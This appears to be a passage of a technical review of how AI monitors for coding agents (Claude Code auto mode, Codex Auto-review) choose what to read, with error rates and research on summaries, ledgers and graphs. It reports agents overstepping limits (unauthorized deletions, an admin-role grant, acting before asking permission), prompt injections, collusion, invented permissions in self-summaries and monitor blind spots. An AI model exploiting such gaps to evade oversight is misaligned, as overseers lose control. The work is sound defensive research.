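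Two of these monitors received the full record up to the current message. One judged the intent of the tasks, and the other judged the agent's latest action. Where both had the same record, missing text can't explain a poor result from judging intent. Some of the other content monitors saw only messages from the user and the tools, so part of their problem was an incomplete record.

Sometimes the action never reaches the monitor, as with most project edits in Claude Code and sandboxed actions in Codex. A better rendering or a better model would not catch harm in those cases. A check can also come after the action has run. In *The Agent Knew*, some agents acted without authorization and then asked for permission. In a set that annotators labelled without knowing the original labels, 51 of 61 such requests read as if the action were still pending. The approver saw an ordinary request, and only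 the environment log showed that the action had already run.

A single false-negative rate combines these failures, so a developer might choose the wrong fix. They might pay for a more capable monitor when most of the missed actions had uninformative descriptions, or expand the descriptions when most of the missed actions had none.

### Extra detail and real monitors

An ideal monitor can ignore what it does not need, so extra detail never makes it worse. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* gives a special case, in which adding a derived description to the original data never raises the Bayes error. In theory, then, it is safe to show a monitor both the raw command and a summary of it.

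A real monitor has limited computation and can be distracted or persuaded, and researchers have measured cases in which monitors did better when they saw less. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a way to think about this. An encrypted message may contain an opponent's entire plan, yet be useless to someone who can't decrypt it. The theory therefore measures information relative to a family V of predictors that an observer could actually use:

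I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here Y is the answer, such as whether an action is harmful, and X is the text. H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about Y left by the best predictor in V without the text, and H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty left by the best predictor in V with the text.

This quantity can't be negative on average, because the best predictor in the family can ignore the text. It can be negative for a single case, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that the model would then have done better without the input. Estimates of the average also assume that new cases resemble those used to find the best predictor. But a general-purpose language model used as a monitor wasn't chosen as the best predictor for one company's agent, and an attacker has an incentive to produce unusual cases. Extra text could therefore lower the monitor's accuracy even on average.

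The same theory explains why processing can help a real monitor. Decrypting a message gives an ordinary observer information it can use, even though an observer with unlimited computation could have learned the same things from the encrypted version. In the branch example, the project's full history may show that the login branch holds unmerged work, but a monitor would have to trace thousands of changes correctly to see this. A single line from a reliable program stating that fact could be more useful to the monitor than the entire history.

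## Choosing which parts of the record the monitor sees

Anthropic and OpenAI offer coding agents with automatic monitors and have published what those monitors read. The monitors' inputs differ most in their coverage of the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls. Claude Code's auto mode withholds both from the monitor, while Codex's Auto-review includes some of each.

### How auto mode reviews an action

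Suppose a user asks Claude Code to clean up old branches. The agent lists the branches and then requests a command that deletes three of them from a shared server. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies any rules that the user or their company has written for particular commands. It then lets through read-only actions and file edits inside the project, except edits to certain protected files. Nearly everything else, including this deletion, goes to the monitor.

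A filter prepares the rendering. When Anthropic first described auto mode in March 2026, the filter kept the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It dropped tool results, the agent's messages and the short description the agent attaches to a command. The monitor would therefore see the user's request and the deletion command, including the names of the three branches, but not the list the agent chose them from.

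By November 2026 the filter also dropped tool calls that only look something up, such as file reads and searches. The monitor now receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that the agent also reads, and, before some destructive commands, a report from Git. Anthropic describes these inputs only for requests that Claude Code itself sends to the monitor. Anthropic's servers now handle the review in a growing number of sessions, and the same filter may not apply there.

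The monitor is a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now Claude Sonnet 5 by default. In Anthropic's published design, the monitor is told to block when in doubt and first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, it reads the same text again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second verdict decides. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

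### How Auto-review handles the same request

Codex needs approval to delete branches from a server if its sandbox blocks network access. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation page, Codex sends the request to a separate reviewing agent instead of a person.

The reviewing agent reads the exact request and a compact transcript. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the updates Codex showed the user, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but it leaves out Codex's hidden reasoning. The reviewing agent can also run read-only checks to gather missing facts, but rarely does. In the branch example, it might list the branches and check which ones hold unmerged work. It then approves or denies the request and gives its reasons. After a denial, Codex has to find a materially safer way or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, end Codex's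 turn.

| Part of the record | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Kept | Kept |
| Agent's messages to the user | Dropped | Some kept |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | Dropped | Dropped |
| Tool calls | Kept, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones kept |
| Tool results | Dropped | Relevant ones kept |
| Facts looked up for the review | Git's report before some destructive commands | Read-only checks, rarely used |

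### The agent's own words

A monitor can learn from an agent's explanation what an obscure command is for, but the explanation can also contain an excuse, so Anthropic withholds it. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent asserts that the thing it wants to delete is definitely its own. An agent that sincerely mistook a colleague's branch for its own would write the same sentence as an agent that was right, so the sentence is of little use to a monitor that can't check it.

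Codex's reviewing agent can do some checking, because it may have the tool outputs and can look at the project itself. Trębacz and colleagues place more emphasis on the separation between the two agents. The main agent is optimized to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a request for approval as an obstacle. The reviewing agent only has to decide whether a single action should run. But it still reads updates the main agent wrote under that pressure. Trębacz and colleagues don't compare its verdicts with and without the updates, so their results don't show whether the updates help or mislead it.

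Neither monitor reads the agent's hidden reasoning, so both can miss a harmful plan that the reasoning reveals if the action looks harmless. Both companies regard separate monitoring of the reasoning as a complement to these monitors.

### Tool results and prompt injection

Dropping tool results protects the monitor from prompt injection. In Anthropic's example, a file contains instructions for the agent to send the project's secret settings to an outside address. The monitor never reads the file, but it can still block the upload because the user didn't ask for it.

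The agent does read the file and may follow the instruction, so auto mode also scans tool results before they reach the agent and adds a warning when something resembles an injection. To succeed, the attacker has to get past the scan, redirect the agent, and have it request an action that the monitor approves. The attacker can no longer address the monitor directly, because the filter removes the text that an attacker can change most freely.

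A monitor that sees only the user's request and the agent's command lacks information about where the command's details came from. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared computing cluster. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Such a monitor can't determine whose job it is, or whether the agent found the job's identifier in a search or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation and instructs the monitor to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. The missing information then leads to more unnecessary blocks but less missed harm.

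Auto mode is similarly cautious about some deletions. The monitor blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder if the command names the folder only through a variable (a placeholder for a value) and the value doesn't appear anywhere in the monitor's text. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can clear the block by naming the exact path, or the agent can clear it by repeating the command with the path written out. Either way, the monitor's text includes the path before the deletion runs.

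### The user's messages

Both designs keep the user's messages because a command that suits one request can go far beyond another. In an incident Anthropic reports from its own use, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The monitor detected the mismatch, which the command alone would not have shown because companies sometimes need to grant administrative roles.

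User messages are harder to identify when agents delegate work. If one agent gives a task to a second, the instruction appears in the second agent's record as a user message, so a monitor that read only that record would treat the task as authorized by the user. Anthropic therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while the real user's request is still available, and reviews the second agent's actions before its results go back. Such checks may not cover every risk of using several agents. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that monitoring each action cut a compromised agent's success by 60 percentage points in a coding test, but gave no measurable protection against agents that colluded.

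### Anthropic's comparison of inputs

Anthropic chose its filter partly by testing alternatives. Showing the monitor only the tool calls gave the lowest false-negative rate, but the monitor then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. Including the user's messages let the monitor recognize those requests. When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and the tool results, the monitor performed worse on Anthropic's set of overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and reduces the influence of the agent's framing on the verdict.

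Extra text can't harm an ideal monitor, so the fall in performance must come from how a real monitor uses the text. The paper *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* likewise found that current monitors often perform better with less information.

Anthropic gives no figures for the alternatives in its comparison, and its set of real overeager actions is small. Because it added the agent's messages and the tool results together, either could have caused the drop. Overeager actions also involve no attacker, so the comparison can't measure how much the filter helps against prompt injection. To support that benefit, Anthropic relies mainly on the argument that text the monitor never reads can't manipulate it.

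The rendering with only tool calls shows why an input should not be chosen for its low false-negative rate alone. Without the user's request, the monitor could not distinguish a deletion the user had ordered from one the agent had decided on. Blocking both catches more harm, but it also brings back the interruptions that lead users to turn off their restrictions.

### Error rates in two stages

The false-positive and false-negative rates that Anthropic published for auto mode depend heavily on the second stage.

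| | Employees' tool calls blocked (10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (52) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage alone would have blocked about 850 of the employees' 10,000 tool calls. The second stage released about 810 of these, which left 40 blocked. The first stage also stopped 982 of the 1,000 artificial leaks, but the second stage released 39 of those 982.

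Both stages read the same text, so the additional misses come from how the second stage weighs it, not from missing information. A developer willing to interrupt work twenty times as often could act on the first stage's verdicts alone and miss far fewer harmful actions. Changing the second stage can't bring the false-negative rate below that of the first, because the second stage never reviews actions the first has allowed.

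The 17% comes from only 52 actions. If these actions were a random sample of overeager actions, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for the artificial leaks is narrower, at about 4% to 7%.

Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. The set therefore excludes actions that looked harmless to the employee and to every later check. Mimicry attackers try to produce such actions, so a larger set collected in the same way would give a more precise figure but would still miss them. The artificial leaks are closer to an attack because many are disguised in some way, but they represent only the disguises that Anthropic included in its test.

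### Visible danger and mistaken consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project), and the agent was about to force-push, an operation that can overwrite the project's shared history. The monitor recognized the risk but accepted the general request as permission. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later.

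The monitor made these errors by misjudging words that the filter had kept, so a fuller rendering might not prevent them. Including the agent's messages might make them worse by giving the monitor more reasons to assume consent. "Most" may refer to only a handful of cases, because there were few misses among the 52. Still, the finding is consistent with the comparison of inputs, in which a monitor without the user's messages missed less harm. Those messages contain the evidence of consent, but also vague phrases that a monitor can mistake for it.

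Anthropic tried to correct the problem by changing the monitor's instructions, but as of March 2026 it had found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Under the current documentation, a user who wants to clear a block has to name both the action and the particular thing that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. Anthropic explains that merely telling Claude it can force-push does not clear the block. Each approval normally covers only one action.

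Anthropic's auto mode now has a category of actions that the monitor is never supposed to approve, whatever the user has written. It includes sending code or secrets to an outside party. Anthropic says users who want such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Misreading the user's wishes therefore can't lead the monitor to approve these actions, but the monitor still has to recognize that an upload belongs in the category. The 17% figure dates from before this change.

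### What OpenAI measured

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review's recall, the share of harmful actions it catches, was 90.3% on artificial cases of overeagerness. These cases covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. On artificial prompt injections, recall was 99.3%, but that figure includes only attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data.

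When the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, recall on prompt injections fell to 90.2%. They explain that Auto-review allowed most of the additional cases because the actions were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with its decisions. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be disagreements about what counts as harmful. The difference still matters when choosing a monitor, because the higher figure excludes deletions, which are among the most familiar ways a coding agent can do damage.

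A third result, 96.1% on the hard part of the MonitoringBench benchmark, uses a more lenient measure. Auto-review succeeds on a test session if it rejects any action in the session. This is reasonable if one rejection stops the whole plan, but it is less informative about whether the monitor would catch the most harmful step.

Auto-review missed overeager actions in about 10% of OpenAI's cases and auto mode missed them in 17% of Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that Auto-review is the better monitor. OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used real ones, and the companies may have defined harmful actions differently. They also measured false positives differently. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which implies a false-positive rate of 0.9% if all those requests were harmless. There is reason to doubt that they were, because testers in Anthropic's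 own experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at recognizing risk and at working out what the user wanted, and Auto-review used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low level of reasoning. Comparing the two products therefore mixes the effect of the rendering with the effect of the model that reads it.

OpenAI has also updated Auto-review since publishing these scores in April 2026, releasing a new version that summer. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk*, OpenAI now requires Auto-review for its own use of Codex, and by October it had revised the monitor to block attempts to disable other monitoring.

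### Actions that never reach the monitor

These recall figures cover only actions that a monitor reviewed, and 9,280 of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot never reached one. Trębacz and colleagues include these unreviewed actions in a second usability figure, which shows that 99.93% of all actions went ahead without a denial. Interruptions were therefore rare, but the figure doesn't measure harm among the 9,280.

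A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let c be the share of harmful actions that reach the monitor and f the monitor's false-negative rate on those actions. The share of harmful actions that run is then

1 − c(1 − f).

If only 80% of harmful actions reach a monitor and it misses 10% of those, 28% of harmful actions run. Even if the monitor missed nothing, 20% would still run. Nobody has published the share of harmful actions that reach the monitor (c) for either product. The snapshot isn't enough to estimate it, because harmful actions may be much more common among actions that cross the sandbox's boundary than among those that stay inside.

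A sandbox makes that likely, since an action without network access can't send data to an outside server, but the action can still damage files that the agent has permission to edit. Claude Code has a similar risk because most edits inside the project skip the monitor. Anthropic justifies this by saying that users can review such edits with version control software such as Git, but this is a weaker justification for work that hasn't been committed yet.

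Users' own rules also keep some commands from the monitor. When Claude Code enters auto mode, it suspends rules broad enough to let any program run, but keeps narrow rules that approve one kind of command. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule may let through a destructive argument that the rule's author did not anticipate, because the monitor never reads the command. A company can choose a setting that sends almost every shell command to the monitor, but this delays commands that would otherwise have run at once.

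### A direct comparison with prompt injections

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against the same prompt injections, using the versions available on July 17, 2026. The test had 72 scenarios, each run ten times, and Anthropic had no access to them beforehand. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded.

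The runs without monitors suggest that this result comes mostly from the agents' own resistance to the injections, rather than from withholding tool results. With no monitor, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts without Auto-review, and Auto-review cut that rate by about two thirds.

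The test therefore shows that Auto-review provided substantial protection, but it gives very little evidence about the protection from auto mode's monitor. It doesn't show how many of the 42 successful attacks reached the reviewing agent. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, without the safeguards the companies build into theirs. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the results.

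### Adding facts about the project

A monitor can also get more information without reading everything that tools return, if a trusted program looks up the few facts that decide whether an action is harmful. Anthropic moved toward this approach after a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company.

Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, in three collections that covered broad failures, data leaks and threats related to safety. It shared recommendations and a set of successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more context, including the project's Git state and whether a repository (the store of a project's files and their history) is public. It also added rules about handling data.

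Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved monitor caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across the shared and separate sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The combined figure could overstate the progress because it includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the monitor. If the monitor had also started with a 12% miss rate on the separate set, the changes there would imply a final rate just under 8%, and most of the improvement would have carried over to new attacks.

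The cause of the improvement is less clear. The context and the rules changed together, and Anthropic has published no test that adds the context alone. It also hasn't published false-positive rates from before and after the pilot, so the monitor may have caught more attacks partly by becoming stricter. The attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from Claude unprompted, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

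These facts should help the monitor tell harmful commands from harmless ones. Sending code to a company's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may leak it. The two commands can look alike, so the monitor needs to know what kind of repository will receive the code. Some Git commands discard changes that the user has not saved in the project's history, and they are harmless if there are no such changes. Claude Code now runs a status check itself before such a command and shows the monitor whether there is any unsaved work. The check includes new files that Git is not yet tracking, even if the project's settings would normally leave them out of the status report.

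The status check reports unsaved changes in the working files, but not whether another branch holds unmerged work, so it would not resolve the branch example. Finding unmerged work takes a different lookup, which someone has to think of in advance.

A fact can be in the record without reaching the monitor. In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the monitor normally treats a repository as private unless its address and name suggest otherwise or earlier text visible to the monitor shows that it is public. If the agent runs a command whose output shows that the repository is public, the output alone doesn't reach the monitor, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. The user can solve this by mentioning in a message that the repository is public. Anthropic's August article describes a check of the destination before code leaves the project, so the monitor may get this information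 another way in some sessions.

Codex's reviewing agent avoids some of this difficulty because it can look up facts that nobody anticipated it would need. But OpenAI describes such checks as rare, and the agent has little reason to make one when the rendering appears complete. What it reads during a check may also contain text that an outsider wrote, which is the risk that auto mode's filter was meant to remove.

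Auto mode handles part of the question of origin with fixed trust rules. By default, it trusts the project's folder and the remote repositories already connected to the project when the session started. The monitor treats any repository the agent connects later as external. Companies can add their own servers and storage to the trusted list in plain language, as they would describe them to a new engineer. Anthropic does not accept such entries from settings files inside the project, because a project from elsewhere could then include its own exceptions.

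Companies can also write a small program that attaches a note to a tool result. The monitor sees the note, which Anthropic labels as context from the application, but not the result. For instance, after the agent lists the old branches, the program could check each one and report that the login branch holds a week of unmerged work.

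## Summaries and structured records of long sessions

A fixed filter may still leave too much text from a long session, or from hundreds reviewed together. Developers then have a language model summarize the record, or have a program turn it into a table or graph. Most of these methods suit reviews after the fact, because the monitor has to wait for the shorter record. This extra step can also remove evidence.

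### Summaries of summaries

In the system that Sumers and colleagues described in February 2025, a model first summarizes each interaction in a fixed structure that covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used. A model then reads many of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary that breaks down what the user has been doing, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions.

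The instructions also define several tiers of harm, with examples of each. The model assigns a tier to the interaction or to the user's whole pattern of use, and that tier determines which reports people read. A reviewer starts with the usage summary and, if it points to a violation, opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

In Anthropic's click farm example, a classifier that scores each interaction alone gives every fraudulent click a low score, so the average is low too. A model that reads the summaries together can detect that the same account keeps clicking the same advertisements. This works even though each summary omits detail, because the repetition is the evidence. The summaries must still preserve which site the user visited and what the click did, or the fraud would look like interface testing.

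The summarizer is also instructed to flag overtly harmful use that no definition covers, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives under this instruction. A classifier trained on a fixed list of harms might have missed them.

### How good the summaries were

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries with the original interactions, which came from internal red-teaming and real use. They rated each summary's accuracy (whether it invented anything) and completeness on a four-point scale. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to determine harm, which meant any deficiencies were minor.

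Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those summaries, and newer models may well do better. The post reports no separate test on text written to mislead the summarizer, and the two percentages combine red-teaming with ordinary use. Anthropic withheld the summarizer's exact instructions to make such attacks harder.

The effect of a 2% failure rate depends on the harm. A usage summary built from summaries of 300 interactions would include about six that are seriously incomplete. This hardly affects detection of a click farm, because the other 294 show the same pattern. If the harm is a single leaked file, detection depends on one summary, and an attacker would try to make that summary one of the six.

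Anthropic's review process is also better at finding false alarms than omissions. People read the original interactions after a usage summary raises a concern, so anything a summary omits may go unnoticed unless one of Anthropic's separate classifiers flags the interaction.

### Single actions, reasoning and summaries

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether more context helps a monitor recognise harmful sessions. In a sandbox, they gave 52 malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall or altering a company's revenue figures, to agents based on nine language models. A monitor judged each step, and a task counted as detected if the monitor flagged at least one step.

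Monitors that saw only the low-level actions detected 65% of the tasks on average. When they also saw the task instruction and the agent's reasoning, they detected 77%.

| Monitor | Actions only | With instruction and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 78% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 81% |

In one task, the agent copied pictures to another folder, which could be a backup or preparation for theft. The monitor judged this harmless when it saw only the copying. It recognised the harm when it also saw the agent's reasoning, which noted that the agent was supposed to move the pictures "stealthily", a word from the user's instruction. Since the monitor received the instruction and the reasoning together, the 12-point improvement could come largely from the instruction. The two averages also cover slightly different tasks,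 because the researchers left out immediate refusals when they tested the monitors on actions alone.

Reading an agent's reasoning sometimes misled the monitors. One agent overloaded a computer's processor and shut the machine down, and a monitor that read its reasoning accepted this as a legitimate stress test. For the agent based on Mistral Large 2, all four monitors did worse when they read the reasoning, one of them by nine percentage points.

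Tian and colleagues also tried hierarchical summarization, using two monitors on the agent based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It improved detection by up to 13%, and the stronger monitor gained more. That monitor had caught 40 of the 52 tasks with the help of the reasoning, so a 13% gain would bring it to about 45 or 47, depending on whether the figure is relative or in percentage points. This is encouraging but small. All 52 tasks were malicious, so the detection rate doesn't show whether the summaries also caused more false alarms.

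### Ledgers for known violations

A ledger is a short factual record that one model writes and another judges. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed ledgers for transcripts in which an agent pays a user's debts to friends. They padded the transcripts with irrelevant emails and file searches, some to more than 50,000 tokens. One model read the whole transcript and filled in a form. A second model read only the form and gave a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

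Each of four violations had its own form:

| Violation | Fields in the ledger |
|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong address | The task and the exact recipient in the tool call |
| Payment to the wrong person for a role | The role, the person who holds it according to the transcript, and the actual recipient |
| A prohibited payment split into smaller ones | The category, the number of payments, and each recipient and amount |
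| Breach of a user's restriction | The restriction, quoted, and what the agent did |

Every form also had space for a short analysis, and all except the split-payment form ended with a pass or fail. No field covered anything else the agent did, such as emailing somebody a private file.

Yang and colleagues measured the suspicion gap, which is the average score of the harmful transcripts minus the average score of matching harmless ones:

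Δ = μ_harmful − μ_harmless.

The largest possible gap is 4, and a gap of zero means the scores don't separate the two groups. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the entire transcript, the gap shrank to almost zero above 50,000 tokens. With ledgers, the gap stayed above 1.5 for most of the violations. The form for user restrictions helped all seven Claude models tested, but the weakest model gained little on the more complex violations.

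Shorter text probably explains only part of the improvement. Each ledger's writer had a specific violation to look for, while the monitor that read the full transcript had general instructions to look for suspicious behaviour and not to treat an action as suspicious just because it lacked explicit authorization. In three of the four forms, the writer also gave a verdict, which the judge had instructions to trust. A fairer comparison would give the same specific question to a monitor that reads the whole transcript.

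Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge 80% to 100% of the split-payment transcripts, depending on their length, apparently because it treated the request as one for help with money laundering. A neutral request only to extract a list of payments avoided the refusals, but the judge then sometimes missed the danger in the plain list. This may be partly because the extraction form had no field for the limit that the payments were evading.

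### Ledgers for rules written later

After an incident, a company may want to check thousands of old sessions against a rule that didn't exist at the time. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested ledgers whose writer doesn't know the rules in advance. The study used 900 transcripts from three collections. The same 12-billion-parameter model, Gemma 4, wrote the ledgers and checked them against the rules.

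One type of ledger had seven fixed sections:

- the user's request and a summary of the agent's actions
- the relevant state of the environment
- each action that changed something, with its target, details and result
- a comparison of the identifiers in those actions with earlier ones
- what the user asked the agent to act on, and what it acted on
- the number of operations
- the user's explicit limits

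The other type was a chronological narrative of about 1,100 tokens, with instructions to include every action's details.

Nagarajan and colleagues audited 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. The narrative recorded that detail alongside the action in 71% of cases, although it had no fields, compared with 30% for the ledger with fixed sections. Fine-tuning the model that wrote the records on good examples raised the ledger's figure to 57%. In one case, the ledger collapsed ten purchases into one line and lost an amount needed to apply a spending rule.

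Such losses matter more when a rule depends on several facts. If each detail independently had a 71% chance of being kept, two details would both be kept about half the time. With a 30% chance each, both would be kept 9% of the time. Real omissions probably cluster, so these figures are only rough.

Some rules combined facts from different parts of a session, such as "no email to an address the user never mentioned". On these rules, the monitor scored 0.78 when it read the narrative and about 0.71 when it read either the fixed sections or the full transcript, where guessing would score 0.5. With false alarms limited to 10%, the monitor caught 60% of the violations when it read the narrative and 6% when it read the full transcript. A model with 31 billion parameters caught 45% when it read the full transcript.

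A simple script that listed each tool call with any addresses, amounts and file names did better than the narrative on rules about a single action, scoring 0.96 against 0.94 on a set of customer-service transcripts. The comparison somewhat favours the script, which had access to tool calls that half of the other renderings lacked. On rules that combined several facts, the script scored 0.50, no better than guessing, because it left out the user's messages.

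The ledgers did worst when the evidence was in long outputs or in the wording of messages. On sessions in which agents operated a computer, the narrative scored 0.77 and the full transcript 0.90. Those transcripts were mostly file contents and command outputs, and the ledgers left out much of that text. The narrative also scored 0.13 lower than the full transcript on two rules that required judging what a message said or whether the user had asked for an action. In one collection, users could also use tools, and the ledgers often failed to record who had acted, so a monitor could blame the agent for something the user had done.

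Checking eight rules against a long transcript took about 50,000 tokens with a ledger, including those used to write it, and 240,000 without one. For a single rule, using a ledger took slightly more tokens than reading the transcript. Ledgers are therefore attractive for repeated audits, but a live monitor that checks each action once would save no tokens. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that try to make the writer omit evidence. They warn that every later check will miss a fact that the ledger leaves out.

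### Graphs of a coding agent's work

A program can also build a structured record without using a language model to write it. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Graphectory, which turns a coding agent's session into a graph. Each point stands for a distinct action, identified by its type and arguments. The program labels each point with the phase of work, the part of the project involved, the steps at which the agent took the action, whether it succeeded each time and what the agent observed. Arrows show the order of the actions and the agent's movement between folders, files and blocks of code. Repeated actions share a single point, so the graph shows a loop when the agent returns to an earlier action.

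Across 3,973 sessions that *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) analyses, these graphs averaged about 35 points, while the logs averaged 35,664 lines.

The same program can shorten the graph to a sequence of phases: finding the problem, changing the code and validating the change. It assigns actions to phases by fixed rules, based on conditions such as whether a command edits a test file and whether the agent has already changed the code. It labels actions that fit none of these phases "general" and leaves them out of the sequence.

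Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, used both records in LivePlan, a monitor that checks each step before it runs. LivePlan looks for ten problems, including submitting a change without validating it, repeating an action in a loop and staying in one phase for more than seven steps. It blocks the more serious ones and sends the agent advice. The share of software problems that agents fixed was 5 to 15 percentage points higher with LivePlan, and the rule checks took only a few milliseconds.

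LivePlan is designed to catch inefficiency and skipped steps, not sabotage. A harmful change made in the usual order, with a validation step at the end, would break none of its rules. Deleting a Git branch would probably count as a general action and disappear from the phase sequence, much as StreamSpot's version of a provenance graph reduced the password file to just another file. The full graph would still contain the command and the branch's name, so a developer could add a rule about them. But it would show that the branch held unmerged work only if the agent had run a command that revealed this.

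### Weak signals lost in compression

Some harm is hard to summarize because no single part of the record looks important. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen. The evidence may be a few short passages in a long, harmless text. An early remark may become important only much later, as when a user mentions that the login branch isn't merged and the agent deletes it 200 steps afterwards. Or several parts may be harmless individually but harmful in combination. A summarizer that updates its notes during the session has to select what to keep before the later steps that show what matters.

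TRACE processes a transcript only once it is complete. A trained model compresses the transcript into 16 vectors (lists of numbers), and a second model takes these and the original text as input. Hong and colleagues compared TRACE with MAGE, which keeps running notes of up to 512 tokens, and with a model they fine-tuned to judge the text directly. They sorted examples from LongSafety, a benchmark of long texts, by type of evidence and measured how many of the unsafe ones each method detected.

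| Evidence | Running notes (MAGE) | Fine-tuned model | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few passages in a long text | 50% | 45% | 61% |
| An early cue with a late consequence | 36% | 39% | 63% |
| Harmless parts, harmful together | 33% | 35% | 61% |

Running notes did much worse when the evidence was delayed or combined, as one would expect if the notes left out early cues. TRACE did about equally well on all three types, though it still missed almost four in ten unsafe cases. In a separate test on 200 texts, the researchers increased the length to more than 8,000 words. The safety score fell from about 78% to 55% with running notes, but only from 79% to 76% with TRACE. They had sorted the paragraphs by relevance to the harm, so the test isolates the effect of length and doesn't resemble a natural session.

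Lost evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned model also did poorly, and it didn't use notes that could have left evidence out. A model may have all the evidence and still fail to connect the parts. TRACE's vectors seem to help models make those connections. When Hong and colleagues replaced a session's vectors with those from another session with the same correct verdict, accuracy on a different benchmark fell from 92% to 82%.

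People can't read the vectors, so a reviewer can't see what the compression kept. The second model also still reads the full text, so TRACE helps with reading a long record but wouldn't make an overlong session fit into the context window.

### Who wrote the words

Suppose an agent deletes three branches and reports that it has "removed stale branches". A summarizer may repeat this as fact. The monitor then receives the agent's opinion that the branches were stale from a writer that seems neutral, even if a filter has removed the agent's own messages. A field for the exact command would show the branch names instead. A verbatim excerpt would include the agent's phrase but also show that the agent wrote it, so the monitor could give it less weight.

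| Record | What it tends to omit | Who chooses the words | Way back to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free summary | Details that seemed minor to the summarizer | The summarizing model | Only if it cites the passage |
| Fixed fields, filled in by a model | Anything without a field, and details merged into one entry | The form's designer and the model | Only if a field gives the location |
| Fixed fields, filled in by a program | Context, and anything its rules don't recognise | The log's authors and the program's rules | Easy if it keeps step numbers |
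| Verbatim excerpts | Surrounding text and passages nobody selected | The user, the agent or an outsider | By searching for the same words |

*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* examines a design in which one monitor selects suspicious excerpts and a second model scores them. The second model receives the exact wording, but that includes any excuse or prompt injection in the excerpt. If the harm lies in a combination of ordinary steps, there may be no suspicious excerpt to select.

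Who writes a summary matters most when the agent summarizes its own session, as when a coding agent compacts its history. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) looks for statements about permissions in such summaries that the full record contradicts. In one example, a summary turned a rejected request into a general approval requirement that nobody had imposed. Only a small share of summaries contained such errors, and this one would make the agent more cautious. The opposite error could give the agent a permission that the user never granted. The paper also cites a red-teaming study in which a misaligned agent could put invented facts into its summaries. A monitor that needs to know what the user authorized should therefore get the user's original messages, even after the agent has switched to a summary.

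### Returning to the original

Attaching the full record to a summary doesn't always help. When Nagarajan and colleagues added the full log of actions to their narrative ledgers, scores rose from 0.77 to 0.88 on the computer-use sessions but fell by about 0.09 and 0.13 on two sets of rules. The log was useful where the ledger had omitted something important, but was otherwise a distraction.

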